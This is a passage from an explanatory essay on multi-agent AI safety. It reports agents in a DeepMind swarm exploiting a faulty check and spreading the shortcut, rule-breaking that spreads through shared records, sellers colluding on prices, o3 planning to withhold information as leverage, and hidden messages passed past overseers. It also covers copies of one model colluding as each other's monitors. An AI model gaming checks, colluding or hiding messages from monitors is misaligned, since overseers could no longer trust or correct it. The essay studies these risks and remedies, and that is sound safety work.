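Cutting off communication would probably have reduced the cheating, because agents that learned the method from the library would have had to discover it themselves. The Next Web, however, concludes that it would not have prevented the cheating and would only have removed the audit. The first agent did find the flaw without help and could have used it on the remaining problems, but the organisers could also have audited the proofs without the agents' help. Neither Clark nor The Next Web reports a run without the library, which would test the effect directly.

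Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School that varied what agents saw in shared records. Coding agents worked on exercises with a defective automated test and were told not to bypass it. When the records included a colleague's accepted shortcut, 94% of the agents broke the rules, compared with 4% when the records contained only legitimate work. This suggests a narrower remedy than stopping agents from communicating. The DeepMind organisers could have checked each proof before it entered the library and left the other channels open.

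Vaid also found that in networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% after a planted violation, and that warnings from agents that followed the rules limited its spread. In a separate experiment, a reviewing AI rejected almost every improper solution, but 59 of 172 agents (34%) still broke the rules. They may have lost nothing by trying a shortcut that was rejected, as with the zero credit in DeepMind's warning.

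Agents may also coordinate without a direct channel. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs. They explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list when they didn't. Anthropic counts the matching as collusion too, but it doesn't prove collusion, because sellers who competed hard would also end up at the same price, close to cost. The test is how far above cost the price stayed.

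The best argument for open channels may be that honest agents use them too. In 2026, agents from more than one developer coordinated without permission. Anderson wrote in August, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that there was no evidence that any of them had tried to report or stop it. Anderson suggests that most of the agents that found the hidden channels were already looking for a way to cheat. In the DeepMind swarm, by contrast, every agent had access to the library, including those that would object.

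The swarm's split into cheats and objectors recurred in independent runs, so it wasn't due to chance, but other models may split differently. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a colleague's accepted shortcut in 84 trials and recognised every time that the test was faulty, while other models were much more easily influenced. The 24% figure may therefore apply mainly to Gemini 3.1 Pro agents competing for credit. The proposed sanctions also need to be tested by running the same swarm with and without them.

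### When sharing is free and agents still don't share

The DeepMind system put accepted proofs in the library automatically, so no agent had to decide whether to share them. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studied what happens when sharing is a choice. Ten copies of a model played 20 rounds, and each copy always had two tasks that required four pieces of information. A public directory showed who had each piece. An agent could send a piece at no cost and keep its own copy. The researchers instructed all the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

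A simple program completed 204 tasks on average by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting tasks promptly. The researchers compared eight models from 2025 with this result. To find out why some fell short, they also had a program either make all the requests or answer all of them. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Unaided | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
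|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when it didn't have to decide whether to help, so it understood the tasks. In 39% of its private notes, it planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never reasoned like this.

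The evidence that o3-mini is uncooperative is weaker. Yadav and colleagues also classify it that way, but it answered about 95% of requests when unaided. Its score fell by two thirds when a program took over making requests, although this should have helped. Perhaps the large number of automatic requests confused it.

A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum. Instructions to request, send and submit helped o3 less, but doubled GPT-5-mini's output. A similar bonus might encourage agents to report cheating, but the organisers should give it only for confirmed reports, or agents would gain from false accusations.

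Across the eight models, general capability did not predict performance, though eight is too few to rule out a link. Newer results from Anthropic suggest that capability helps with a related problem. Groups of four agents had to pool their private information to find the better of two options, as in Córdova and colleagues' hiring task. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

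### Collusion

Effective communication between agents can also harm other people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. It can arise without developers intending it, because agents may learn that it benefits them. After petrol stations in Germany adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to collude.

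The cheating in the DeepMind swarm was a mild case, because the cheats were competing for credit and most of them learned the method from a library that anyone could inspect. Collusion is harder to detect when agents hide it in harmless-looking text. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, passed hidden messages to another model without detection 26% of the time. An overseer could have a program reword every message before delivery, which might destroy a signal hidden in the phrasing. But research on watermarks, which are also patterns hidden in text, found that they survive rewording surprisingly well.

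Collusion would also undermine safety methods that use one AI to check another, because these rely on the two not cooperating. If both are copies of the same model, they may be able to collude without communicating. Anthropic found that copies tend to make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently picked the same name for their branch of the code. Anderson recommends that monitors always use a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family.

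### What people outside the conversation need

People outside the agents' conversation can benefit from it only if the messages are readable and someone with the power to act reads them.

The DeepMind agents complained in plain English, but overseers might learn much less from the messages of agents that have developed private conventions in training, as in Hanabi. Overseers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. However, the UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide, because models can solve harder problems without writing it out and have more control over what they do write. Messages between agents may remain useful for longer, because an agent can work alone without explaining itself to its overseers but needs to explain itself to its partners to get their help.

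No person can read everything that 100 agents write, so an AI monitor would probably have to do the first sorting. Complaints are a good place to start, because about a quarter of the agents in the DeepMind swarm objected to the cheating, and the organisers needed only to read those complaints to learn of it.

They also needed to act quickly, because someone who checked the complaints every half hour could have arrived after the last problem had gone. A system could instead stop awarding credit as soon as two agents reported the same flaw, and wait for a person to investigate. Cheats might then file false reports to delay their rivals, so the organisers would need to penalise false reports too.

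When the agents work for several people, those people must also decide who can read the messages. Suppose Ana's agent and Ben's agent negotiate the travel budget on a shared board. If only Ana can read the board, she can see how much Ben's agent is prepared to concede, and Ben can't check whether her agent is being honest with his. If both can read it, each can object before the agents commit them to anything, but the agents can't discuss anything that Ana or Ben wants to keep from the other.
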